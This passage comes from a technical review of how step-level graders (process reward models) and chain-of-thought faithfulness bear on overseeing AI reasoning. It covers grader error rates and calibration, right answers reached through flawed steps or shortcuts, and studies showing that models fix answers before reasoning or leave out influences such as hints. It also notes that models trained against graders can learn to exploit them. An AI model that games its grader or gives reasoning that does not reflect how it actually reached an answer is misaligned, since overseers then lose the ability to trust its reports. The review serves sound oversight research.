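The Monte Carlo grader accepted only 54% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 95% for the judge's grader and 86% for the human one. A grader that predicts whether a solution will succeed would behave this way, since few continuations succeed on such hard problems.

When the graders instead had to pick the best of eight solutions, the order reversed, with 65.9% correct answers for Monte Carlo labels, 65.3% for the judge's labels and 64.9% for human labels. The gaps are tiny, but they show that a grader can be good at picking answers without being good at judging steps. *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) likewise found almost no relation, across seven graders, between how well a grader judged steps and how well it picked answers (a rank correlation of −0.05).

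### Flaws behind right answers

If A is right but its reasoning is flawed, an overseer who has to certify the reasoning needs a grader that still notices the flaw. Zhang and colleagues tested graders on solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning. Every open grader except the two they had built themselves located the first error in fewer than half of these solutions on average.

On the 259 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning, the grader with human labels located the first error in 28% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B in 65%. Each grader's rate was about the same on all flawed Omni-MATH solutions, so a right answer made little difference to how often these graders found the error.

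The team trained a grader on an open set of Monte Carlo labels. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it located 19% of first errors overall but only 10% when the final answer was right. On Omni-MATH, the figures were 4% and 1%. Part of the grader's skill apparently came from detecting that a solution was leading to a wrong answer. The evidence is mixed, however, because the original Math-Shepherd grader showed a smaller drop on MATH and none on Omni-MATH.

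Some graders also seem to have drifted towards judging the answer. In four open graders, more than 40% of solutions had their lowest step score on the last step, which usually states the answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to tuning graders for best-of-N, where only the answer counts. An overseer who sees a low chain score should therefore check which step caused it, because a low score on the last step is more a judgment of the answer than of the reasoning.

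### A newer grader

The graders in the table all date from early 2025 or before, so their error rates are a poor guide to the best graders of 2026. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a 26-billion-parameter grader built by their own company, FuturixAI. It reads the solution once and, without writing any text, gives a probability for each possible location of the first error. Its F1 on ProcessBench was 77.2, against 72.2 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, even though it had not been trained on step labels.

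That is still well below the 87.9 that Zheng and colleagues reported for o1-mini in 2024. The comparison is rough because the two papers ran the test differently. But o1-mini also reasoned at length before giving its verdict, which Zheng and colleagues suggest is why prompted models tend to beat trained graders at finding errors.

### Generous graders and strict graders

Most trained graders give too much credit, which Agrawal and colleagues attribute partly to the training data. In OpenAI's set of human labels, 73% of the steps are correct but only 14% of the complete solutions are, because one wrong step makes the whole solution incorrect. A grader that learns to predict each label separately can do well by calling a step correct whenever it is unsure.

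To build PRMBench, Song and colleagues had GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions, which gave 6,216 test cases. Two of the graders tested, ReasonEval-7B and RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B, recognised at least 95% of the correct steps but on average only 17% of the wrong ones. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because about a quarter of the cases test for redundant or circular steps, and a redundant step doesn't make a solution wrong.

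Other graders are far too strict. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, built 2,995 flawed solutions in a similar way, covering six patterns of reasoning such as breaking a problem into parts or checking an earlier result. Skywork-PRM-7B flagged most steps as wrong, so it was right about 93.0% of the wrong steps but only 22.7% of the correct ones.

The table gives the published accuracies as flag rates. The last column is the first rate divided by the second, or how many times as often a grader flagged a wrong step as a correct one.

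| Grader | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93.0% | 77.3% | 1.2 |
| Math-Shepherd | 56.0% | 26.7% | 2.1 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 35.7% | 12.7% | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 17.0% | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 16.4% | 3.8 |
| o3-mini | 69.0% | 17.4% | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 42.9% | 9.2% | 4.7 |

About 33% of the steps in this test were wrong. A flag from Skywork-PRM-7B would raise the chance that a step is wrong to only 38%, while a flag from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B would raise it to 70%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B misses more than half of the wrong steps, but its flags are much stronger evidence of an error because they are rare.

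A process grader's approval can be weaker evidence than its distrust. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B passed 90.8% of correct steps and 57.1% of wrong ones, so it was only 1.6 times as likely to pass a correct step as a wrong one. For Skywork-PRM-7B, the ratio was 3.2. If an overseer has six low-scoring chains for answer A and two high-scoring chains for answer B, a generous grader may give good reason to doubt the reasoning for A, but its high scores are much weaker evidence that the reasoning for B is sound.

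A grader's strictness also depends on the cut-off between a pass and a flag. Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off for Skywork-PRM-7B that worked best on GSM8K, where it accepted 83% of sound solutions. At the same cut-off, it accepted only 42% of sound Omni-MATH solutions. PRMBench also found that this grader was strict and recognised 30% of correct steps, but the paper gives it two conflicting overall scores (36.2 and 65.1) without explanation.

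### From one doubtful step to six doubtful chains

False alarms build up over a long solution. If a grader wrongly flags 9.2% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one step in 58% of sound nine-step chains (1 − 0.908⁹). But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which has that rate in the table, accepted 83% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions. One likely reason is that its false alarms cluster in a few solutions. Another is that Socratic-PRMBench also counts correct steps that come after a mistake, and Zheng and colleagues point out that the status of such steps is debatable. For example, if step 3 contains the error x = 2, a later step can follow logically from it and still depend on a false value.

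Clustering also matters when several chains score badly. If all six A chains use the same unusual but valid shortcut, a grader that misjudges the shortcut will mark down all six. Their low scores would then be little more than one judgment repeated, much as six matching answers can be one mistake repeated. Low scores on six quite different arguments would be more worrying.

Agrawal and colleagues tried to make a lenient grader more critical. Their method, PRISM, trains the grader to score a right continuation of a partial solution higher than a wrong one. On PRMBench, this cut the share of wrong steps that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B passed from 69% to 47%, but raised the share of correct steps it flagged from 4% to 13%. Each flag therefore became weaker evidence of a mistake: the ratio of the flag rate on wrong steps to the rate on correct steps, calculated as in the table, fell from about 7 to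 about 4.

Some of the new flags could also have a harmless cause. PRISM gets many of its "wrong" continuations by taking a later step from the same solution and presenting it too early. A step like that may be true, so the grader may learn to mark down solutions that skip ahead.

Nearly all these tests are about mathematics, where experts can usually settle whether a step is valid. Li, Yu and colleagues say their method would need further work in fields such as medicine and law, where questions often have no definitive answer. An overseer who uses a grader in those fields has to measure its false alarms again, for example by running it on solutions that specialists have already accepted.

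### Does 0.30 mean 30%?

A grader can rank chains well and still give misleading scores. If a grader is calibrated, about 30% of the chains it scores at 0.30 are right. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) measures calibration in two common ways.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

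Brier score = (1/n) Σ (prediction − outcome)²

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins, compares the average prediction in each bin with the share that succeeded, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |average prediction − observed success rate|

Suppose a grader scores ten chains 0.3 and ten others 0.9, and five of the first group and seven of the second are right. Both groups' scores are off by 0.2, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20, and the Brier score is 0.27. A grader that gave all twenty chains 0.6, the overall success rate, would not distinguish between them at all, yet it would have an ECE of zero and a better Brier score of 0.24. If the overseer instead replaces the original scores with 0.5 and 0.7, the ECE also falls to zero and the Brier score falls to 0.23, the best of the three. A low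 ECE alone doesn't show that a grader can tell good chains from bad ones.

Changing the scores but keeping their order can't affect best-of-N, which uses only the ranking, but it can change a weighted vote. In the eight-chain example, squaring every score would keep the ranking but turn A's win of 1.80 to 1.75 into a loss of 0.55 to 1.53. What the values mean therefore matters to anyone who adds up scores or sets a pass mark.

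### Overestimated success

Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on partial solutions from six models. They had each model finish its own partial solutions many times and compared how often it reached the right answer with the grader's score. The expected calibration error ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH-500 and from 0.24 to 0.51 on the harder AIME competition problems, where nearly all of the error came from scores that were too high.

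Some of that error may arise because the grader learned mainly to judge whether steps are valid, not whether the model will reach the right answer. A weak model can write three valid steps of a hard problem and still have almost no chance of solving it, so a high score would be correct for the steps but mispredict the outcome. Park and colleagues note that the chance of success depends on which model is writing, and the grader doesn't receive that information.

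Even so, misreading the scores as chances of success can be costly. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a probability C of at least one success is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

A model with a 20% success rate needs 21 attempts for a 99% chance of at least one correct answer (C = 0.99), but if a grader's score puts that rate at 99%, the model will get only one. When Park and colleagues used the raw scores to set the number of attempts, the models made about one attempt per problem. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, then solved 23% of MATH-500, compared with 48% when it always made 64 attempts.

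To fix this, they retrained the last layer of the grader on the observed success rates for 500 problems, so that it predicted low, middle and high estimates instead of a single number. With the low estimate, the same model solved 46% while using 64% of the attempts. On AIME, the ECE fell below 0.10 for all six models. The corrected scores predict those models' success more accurately, but they are no better as evidence that a step is valid.

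### Graders that report their own uncertainty

A score of 0.30 could be a firm estimate or little more than a guess. BetaPRM, which Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) present in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, gives two numbers for each step so that a user can tell these apart. One is the estimated chance of success, μ. The other is a concentration, κ, which is high when the grader is sure of its estimate. Together they define a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, with standard deviation

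σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

With μ = 0.30 and κ = 4, σ is about 0.20, so the true chance of success could easily be 0.5. With κ = 99, σ is about 0.05, so the low score deserves much more weight.

The grader learns both numbers from Monte Carlo counts. If 5 of 16 continuations succeed, an ordinary grader is trained to treat 5/16 as the true success rate, while BetaPRM is trained only to make a count of 5 out of 16 likely. Training penalizes it heavily for being confident and wrong. On four sets of maths problems, many with pictures, choosing among 16 solutions with BetaPRM raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over choosing with an ordinary grader.

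Its ability to detect wrong steps hardly changed, with F1 differences of at most 1.2 points in either direction. That fits the training data, since the counts measure success and not validity. An overseer could use κ to decide how much a low score should count against answer A, but a high κ would not confirm that A's reasoning contains an error.

### What happens to scores under selection

Picking the highest score out of many favours chains that the grader has overrated. Agrawal and colleagues work this out for a simple grader that either passes or fails each chain. Suppose a share p of the chains are right, and the grader passes every right chain but also a share α of the wrong ones. With enough samples, some chain will always pass, and the chance that a passed chain is right is

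p / (p + (1 − p)α)

If 30% of chains are right and the grader passes half of the wrong ones, at most 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35), or 46%, of the chains it passes are right. More samples can't raise this limit, but a grader that passed only 10% of the wrong chains would raise it to 81%.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that passing wrong chains limits accuracy, while failing right ones only slows the search. The second half is true only if the grader never passes a wrong chain. Otherwise, failing right chains lowers the limit too. If the grader fails a share β of the right chains, p becomes p(1 − β) in both places in the formula. With α at one half, raising β from zero to one half lowers the limit from 46% to 30%, which is no better than picking a chain at random.

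Looking only at disagreements is another kind of selection. Suppose there are two possible answers, the vote is right 90% of the time, the grader prefers the right answer 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The vote and the grader then disagree on 26% of questions. The grader is wrong in 69% of those disagreements (18 of the 26 percentage points), although it is wrong on only 20% of all questions. So a grader's average accuracy can be a poor guide to its accuracy when an overseer has to choose between the two answers.

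### What happens to scores under training

Training a model on a grader's scores puts more pressure on the grader than selection does, because the model can learn to write new text that the grader overrates. A common training objective rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. Agrawal and colleagues explain that the best solution to this objective multiplies each step's original probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here β is the strength of the penalty, not the share of right chains that fail.

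Because the score is in an exponent, small errors can have large effects. With β = 0.1, overrating a bad step by 0.5 multiplies its odds against any alternative by e⁵, or about 148. Underrating a good step by 0.5 divides its odds by the same factor, which matters less if other good steps are available.

Agrawal and colleagues also trained a small model using scores from the original Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and, separately, from their more critical version. Training with the critical version gave 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% for the original, but slightly lower scores on two of the six benchmarks. Their results table omits the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether training with either grader improved the model.

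Agnihotri and Kapoor did include such a comparison. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 rounds on their grader's estimate of whether the final answer was right. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, nearly the same as the 76.9% reached with the real answer key, while random rewards added only 0.65 points. They also checked the grader on all 25,600 solutions the model wrote during training. Its ECE was 0.074, about half the 0.141 of an ordinary language-model judge of the same size, and the gap between its scores and the truth stayed stable.

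The result shows that a model doesn't always learn to fool its grader, at least within 100 rounds. It is weaker evidence about step scores, because the reward in this run was for the final answer. The grader also became overconfident on problems that the untrained model mostly failed, giving an average score of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were right. Agnihotri and Kapoor say that models have exploited process graders in other training runs, and that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 avoided learned graders for reasoning partly for this reason.

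If a model was trained against the same grader that judges its chains, the overseer should be especially wary of high scores. Such training tends to remove the flaws the grader can detect and leave the ones it can't, so the two chains for B could score 0.90 and 0.85 without being sound. A grader not used in the training would be a better judge of both answers.

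## How often does a right answer rest on wrong steps?

Suppose the overseer had a perfect grader. If it found every step valid in even one of the B chains, B would have to be right. But it might find a mistake in every one of the eight chains. The overseer would then know which steps were wrong, but not whether to return A or B. How much the mistakes behind A should count against it depends on how often flawed reasoning ends in the right answer.

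### What the experts found

One estimate comes from ProcessBench by Zheng and colleagues, in which experts found a mistake in 521 of the 1,700 solutions with right answers.

| Problem set | Right answers with flawed reasoning | Flawed solutions with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 7 of 207 (3.4%) |
| MATH (competition) | 94 of 500 (18.8%) | 94 of 594 (15.8%) |
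| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 161 of 500 (32.2%) | 161 of 661 (24.4%) |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 259 of 500 (51.8%) | 259 of 759 (34.1%) |

The middle column gives the chance that a right answer has flawed reasoning. The last column gives the chance that a flawed solution has a right answer, which is what an overseer needs after finding a mistake in the reasoning for A.

Every solution with a wrong answer in this test contains a mistake, partly because Zheng and colleagues removed the few (under 1%) in which the experts could find none.

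The share of right answers with flawed reasoning rose with difficulty for all the models that wrote the solutions, and no model was much worse than the rest. One likely reason for the rise is that harder problems had longer solutions, which left more room for mistakes. Solutions averaged about five steps on GSM8K and seven to nine on the two olympiad sets. A model that can't solve a problem may also guess, and some guesses are right.

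All twelve were Qwen or Llama models from 2024. A newer model that can really solve most of these problems would probably make fewer mistakes in the steps leading to its right answers.

### Why the base rate matters

The last column also depends on the even mix of right and wrong answers, which an overseer is unlikely to meet in practice. Suppose a model is right on a share p of questions, a share f of its right answers have flawed reasoning, and all its wrong answers do. Then the chance that a flawed solution has the right answer is

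pf / (pf + 1 − p)

If a model is right 80% of the time and f is 51.8%, the Omni-MATH rate, about 414 of every 1,000 solutions would have a right answer and flawed reasoning, and 200 would have a wrong answer. So 67% of these 614 flawed solutions would still have the right answer. The table repeats this calculation for other rates.

| Flaw rate taken from | Model right 20% of the time | 50% | 80% | 95% |
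|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1% | 3% | 12% | 40% |
| MATH | 4% | 16% | 43% | 78% |
| OlympiadBench | 7% | 24% | 56% | 86% |
| Omni-MATH | 11% | 34% | 67% | 91% |

These figures are only illustrative, because f would change with p. A model that got 95% of olympiad problems right would surely reach fewer of its answers by luck than the 2024 models did.

Finding a flaw multiplies the odds that the answer is right by f. This cuts the odds to about one twenty-ninth at the GSM8K rate but only halves them at the Omni-MATH rate. A confirmed mistake is therefore strong evidence against the answer in a grade-school problem, but fairly weak evidence in an olympiad problem.

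Flaws in all six A chains would be stronger evidence against A than a flaw in one, but it's hard to know how much stronger. If flaws occurred independently at the Omni-MATH rate, six chains with the right answer would all be flawed only about 2% of the time (0.518⁶). But the chains all attempt the same problem, and if it has one hard step that the model always guesses, all six will be flawed even when A is right.

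### Newer models

Frontier models from 2026 still reach some right answers through flawed working. In the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues labelled, 24 of the 154 right answers (16%) had flawed working. Those 24 made up 22% of all the flawed solutions.

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in mathematics in *The Open Proof Corpus*. They took 112 problems from 2025 competitions, kept only solutions with the right final answer, and had experienced olympiad contestants judge whether each proof was valid. When a valid proof was required as well as a right answer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%, though the two had similar accuracy on final answers alone.

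The paper also reports that only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. This is consistent with the first figure if it is a share of all problems, including those o3 got wrong. If it is a share of only the right answers, about 40% of them had a flawed proof.

Some of Gemini's 8% may be grading error. Two judges grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, so Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time. If judges wrongly fail 5% of sound proofs and wrongly pass 5% of flawed ones, a model with flaws in only 3% of its proofs would appear to have flaws in about 8%. Grading error that small could not explain the result for o3.

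### Shortcuts on hard science problems

A solution can also reach the right answer without the reasoning that the problem was meant to test. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looked for such shortcuts in 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It counted a solution as a shortcut if a guess, a search or a half-remembered formula replaced an essential part of the derivation. The share of right answers that involved a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1.

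Their published rates also show how often solutions with and without shortcuts were right.

| Model | Right answers that used a shortcut | Accuracy with a shortcut | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21% | 46% | 49% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 18% | 46% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 26% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 43% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24% | 21% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 7% | 14% |

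An overseer who finds a shortcut has almost no reason to trust the answer less if it came from Claude Opus 4.7 or Qwen3.7-Max, but good reason to if it came from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8. The shortcut may not cause the lower accuracy, though, because models may use shortcuts mainly on problems they find hard.

The rates are rough, because a panel of AI judges identified the shortcuts. On 300 solutions that experts also labelled, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and flagged 17% of the solutions the experts considered clean. These errors would also make the two accuracy columns look more alike than they should.

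Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed so many shortcuts. But with those two error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions really used a shortcut, as may well be true of the better models. However, the 17% false-alarm rate is probably too high for ordinary clean solutions. The 300 were chosen to include many that an earlier judge had found suspicious, and the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems. A correction for this sampling, based on the earlier judge, raised the estimated share of mathematics solutions with shortcuts from 31% to about 37% for three strong models.

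### More samples do not close the gap

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, tested whether drawing more samples and keeping the best one avoids flawed solutions. They sampled from Llama models and Qwen models specialised in mathematics, chose among the samples by best-of-N or a weighted vote, and read the selected solutions by hand.

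With more samples, the share of problems with a right answer generally rose, and so did the share with both a right answer and sound reasoning, but the gap between the two remained. The scores came from a model trained to predict whether the final answer is right, so selecting by score did not specifically favor sound solutions over those that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

The gap was wider when Wang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any sample had the right answer. This affects claims about what a perfect selector could achieve. Bay and Yearick found the right answer somewhere among a small model's samples on 88% of problems, but some of those answers may have been lucky, with no sound solution among the samples for even a perfect selector to choose.

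Size alone did little to reduce the share of right answers that rested on flawed steps. On competition problems, that share was lower for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model than for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors. The study did not include models that reason at length before answering, so the gap might be smaller for them.

### What counts as a flaw?

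The highest rates come from an audit of three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of their right answers. On GSM8K the rates were 44% to 63%, compared with 3.5% in ProcessBench.

Different models are unlikely to explain all of that gap, since ProcessBench also includes solutions by small models. The two studies measured different things. Advani had three language models score every step as 1, 0.5 or 0, and called a solution flawed if its average was below 0.8. A five-step solution with one completely wrong step averages exactly 0.8 and passes, while one with three slightly doubtful steps averages 0.7 and fails. Advani found that the three judges mostly agreed with one another, but this doesn't show that experts would have agreed with them.

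The other studies also drew the line in different places.

| Study | What makes a solution flawed | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Any false, illogical or misapplied step, or a missing justification that affects validity | Unusual methods without errors |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | A serious error, a non-obvious step called trivial, or skipped heavy algebra | A small slip that is easy to fix |
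| Ren and colleagues | A shortcut in place of the essential derivation | Honest errors elsewhere |
| Wang and colleagues | A jump in reasoning, or an error of logic, calculation or concept | Minor errors that don't affect the answer |
| Advani | An average step score below 0.8 | One wrong step among five |

Because of these differences, the rates can't be read as a trend over time. None of the studies shows that right answers with flawed reasoning became more or less common between 2024 and 2026.

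The kind of flaw also affects how much it should count against an answer. A false step is the most direct threat, since the answer may depend on it, but mistakes can cancel out. In Advani's example, a model calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. The multiplier should be 0.15, and 80 times 0.2 is 16, but 12 is the right answer. The two mistakes may have cancelled out by luck, or the model may have already had the answer and written steps to fit.

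A missing justification is different because the unsupported claim may well be true. One olympiad problem in the Open Proof Corpus asks for a proof that three points lie on a triangle's inscribed circle. xAI's Grok 3 Mini checked the claim on particular triangles, attributed the small discrepancies to rounding, and concluded that it always holds. The claim is true, and the checks are some evidence for it, but they don't prove it. To decide whether to believe such a claim, an overseer should ask how often the model's unsupported claims turn out to be true.

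Shortcuts vary even more. Ren and colleagues describe a problem that asks for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root of the product to estimate the size of the primes, tested nearby numbers, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so a match proves the answer is right.

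In another of their examples, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that the percentage matched, and stopped. The answer was right, but the model never calculated the percentages for thallium carbonate and thallium nitrate, which are 87% and 77%. If either had been close to 81%, the check would not have shown which salt was correct.

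A grader that looks for wrong steps detects shortcuts poorly. When Ren and colleagues ran a ProcessBench-style grader on solutions with right answers, it found no error in 15% of those with shortcuts and flagged 53% of those without. An overseer therefore can't tell from a low chain score what kind of flaw the reasoning has, or whether it has one.

### What a real flaw means for choosing an answer

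An overseer who has confirmed a mistake can often learn more by checking whether the answer depends on it. One way is to correct the step and redo the rest of the solution. If the answer changes, the original chain no longer supports A. If it stays the same, as in the physics problem where two energies differed slightly but both fell below the limit, the mistake is almost no evidence against A. On hard problems this check can take as much work as solving the problem, but it uses information that an average flaw rate leaves out.

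*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) reports that models often make errors in their own proofs that they reject when they see the same inference on its own. An overseer could therefore show the model a doubtful step by itself and ask whether it follows. The paper's automatic proof checker ignores minor slips in notation and locates the first substantive error, so trivial mistakes don't count against an answer.

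If the flaw is a gap or a shortcut, the overseer can ask for the missing argument. But failure to produce one is weak evidence that the answer is wrong, because models can get problems right that they cannot, or will not, solve rigorously. Ren and colleagues told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and let them say when they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. The share of problems with a right answer and no shortcut also fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%.

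Some question formats also leave little room for luck. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on logic puzzles with four candidate conclusions, only one of which follows from the given facts and rules. The puzzles use invented words, so models can't rely on knowledge of the world. The generator builds a proof for every candidate, then breaks three of them by removing or changing a single fact or rule, so the wrong candidates look much like the right one. An automatic logic solver confirmed the answer key on 1,000 sampled puzzles from each configuration.

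Training rewarded only the final answer and continued until models were right about 90% of the time. If such a model solved some puzzles properly and guessed blindly on the rest, only about 4% of its right answers would be lucky guesses. The steps could still contain other mistakes, because the reward didn't depend on them. But a right answer is far less likely to be luck here than on a problem whose answer a model can recall or guess and then check. Rewarding right answers is also less likely to reinforce bad reasoning in a setting like this.

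### What it means for certifying the reasoning

These base rates don't matter for certification, because a chain with a real flaw fails regardless of its answer. But the overseer has to decide in advance which flaws count, based on what the reasoning is for. A student may need every step explained, while an engineer who plans to reuse a method on new cases needs to know that it didn't work by luck.

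Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, accept a solution only if its answer is right and each step follows from the problem statement, an earlier step or a standard mathematical fact. A language model applies this test. The team checked its verdicts on 200 solutions by comparing them with GPT-5.4's and settling the disagreements by hand, and found that 93.5% were accurate.

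The search for six primes could pass this standard if the model wrote out its calculations, although Ren and colleagues would still reject it. Someone who only needs the factors could reasonably certify that solution, but an examiner testing whether the model understands number theory could not.

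## Do the written steps produce the answer?

Marking an answer down for faulty steps makes most sense if those steps led to the answer. But a model may settle on an answer before it writes anything. In that case, a mistake in the steps could not have misled it, and several differently worded arguments for the answer might all be justifications for the same guess. An overseer therefore has reason to check whether the model used its steps, as well as whether they are correct.

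### Validity and faithfulness

A chain is faithful if its written steps reflect how the model reached its answer, whether or not those steps are valid.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of steps that are valid but not faithful. When researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, they found that the model relied partly on a stored pattern for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". When they asked how it had found the sum, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is valid and gives 95, but the description left out the stored pattern.

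A question from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the reverse. In an invented population, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's written steps. The model used the false number to calculate 6%, which wasn't among the options, and then picked 4.67%.

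Most experiments test only one part of faithfulness, whether changing the steps changes the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) calls steps load-bearing if they constrain the answer in this way. Load-bearing steps can still omit other influences on the model.

### The first tests

Turpin and colleagues looked for such omissions in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the examples in a prompt so that the right option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, which cut accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

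Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open reasoning models, adding hints to 498 questions, such as an answer suggested by a user. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Acknowledgments appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final responses, according to a keyword count. A grader that sees only the final response could miss most of these acknowledgments.

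Lanham and colleagues tested a large Anthropic model by cutting its chains of thought short and asking for an answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Larger models generally depended less on their written steps.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for a model's answer in its internal activity just before it began to reason. They gave five Gemma and Qwen models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, four types of yes-or-no question. For each type, they compared the average activity on questions the model went on to answer "yes" with the average on those it answered "no". The difference gave them a direction they could use to predict the model's answers to new questions.

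The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 7B. The prediction score is the chance that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last two columns each cover 50 questions that the model initially answered correctly.

| Question type | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning | Prediction score | Answer changed: steps removed | Answer changed: wrong steps inserted |
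|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 75% | 87% | 1.00 | 6% | 78% |
| Logical deduction | 78% | 89% | 0.78 | 10% | 36% |
| Social norms | 87% | 86% | 1.00 | 0% | 14% |
| Sports | 80% | 87% | 0.96 | 10% | 42% |

Except in logical deduction, the model's activity revealed the answer almost perfectly before the first step. But the last two columns show that the steps can still change an early answer. On the anachronism questions, the model usually gave the same answer without its steps, yet it usually followed misleading steps when given them. So an overseer can't conclude that steps have no influence just because the model would have given the same answer without them.

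Cox and colleagues also pushed the model's activity along the "yes" or "no" direction while it wrote. This often flipped the answer, and more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. In one case, the model correctly worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then accepted the statement that the sports car was the newest. In another, the model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

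The pushes continued while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have acted partly on that answer directly rather than on an earlier decision. On GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, early predictions were much weaker, except on anachronisms, and the pushes hardly changed the model's answers.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a probe, a small predictor, to identify a model's final answer from its internal activity. They compared the probe with a language model that read the chain of thought so far and judged whether it had reached an answer.

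On MMLU, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, the probe could often identify the answer near the start, well before the text revealed it. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, both methods started near chance and improved more gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so even on the hard questions, its text still lagged behind its internal answer.

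### Corrupting one step

Another way to test whether a model uses a step is to replace it with a wrong one. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this at different positions in a chain, removed everything after the wrong step, and measured how strongly the model still favoured the right answer. If m is its margin over the best alternative, their measure is

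reliance = 100 × (m before − m after) / |m before|

A fall from 4 to 1 gives a reliance of 75. A rise from 4 to 6 gives −50, meaning the model favoured the right answer more strongly after the corruption.

On GSM8K, average reliance was about 96 for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. On logic puzzles with invented words, it was 20.6 for Llama, 84.3 for DeepSeek and −52.5 for Gemma, although each model solved at least 99% of the puzzles. An overseer therefore can't tell from a model's accuracy how much the model relies on its written steps.

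Ye and colleagues report that the effect of corrupting a step peaks 70–85% of the way through a chain, and they conclude that later steps matter little. But on the logic puzzles, the effect peaked at the last step for two of the three models. Because the researchers cut each chain at the corrupted step, a weak effect could also mean that the earlier steps had already given the model enough to answer.

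Jia and Mu let the model continue from the corrupted step. In their main experiment, errors a quarter of the way through the reasoning led to wrong answers 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for errors three-quarters of the way through. One reason is that more steps can build on an early error.

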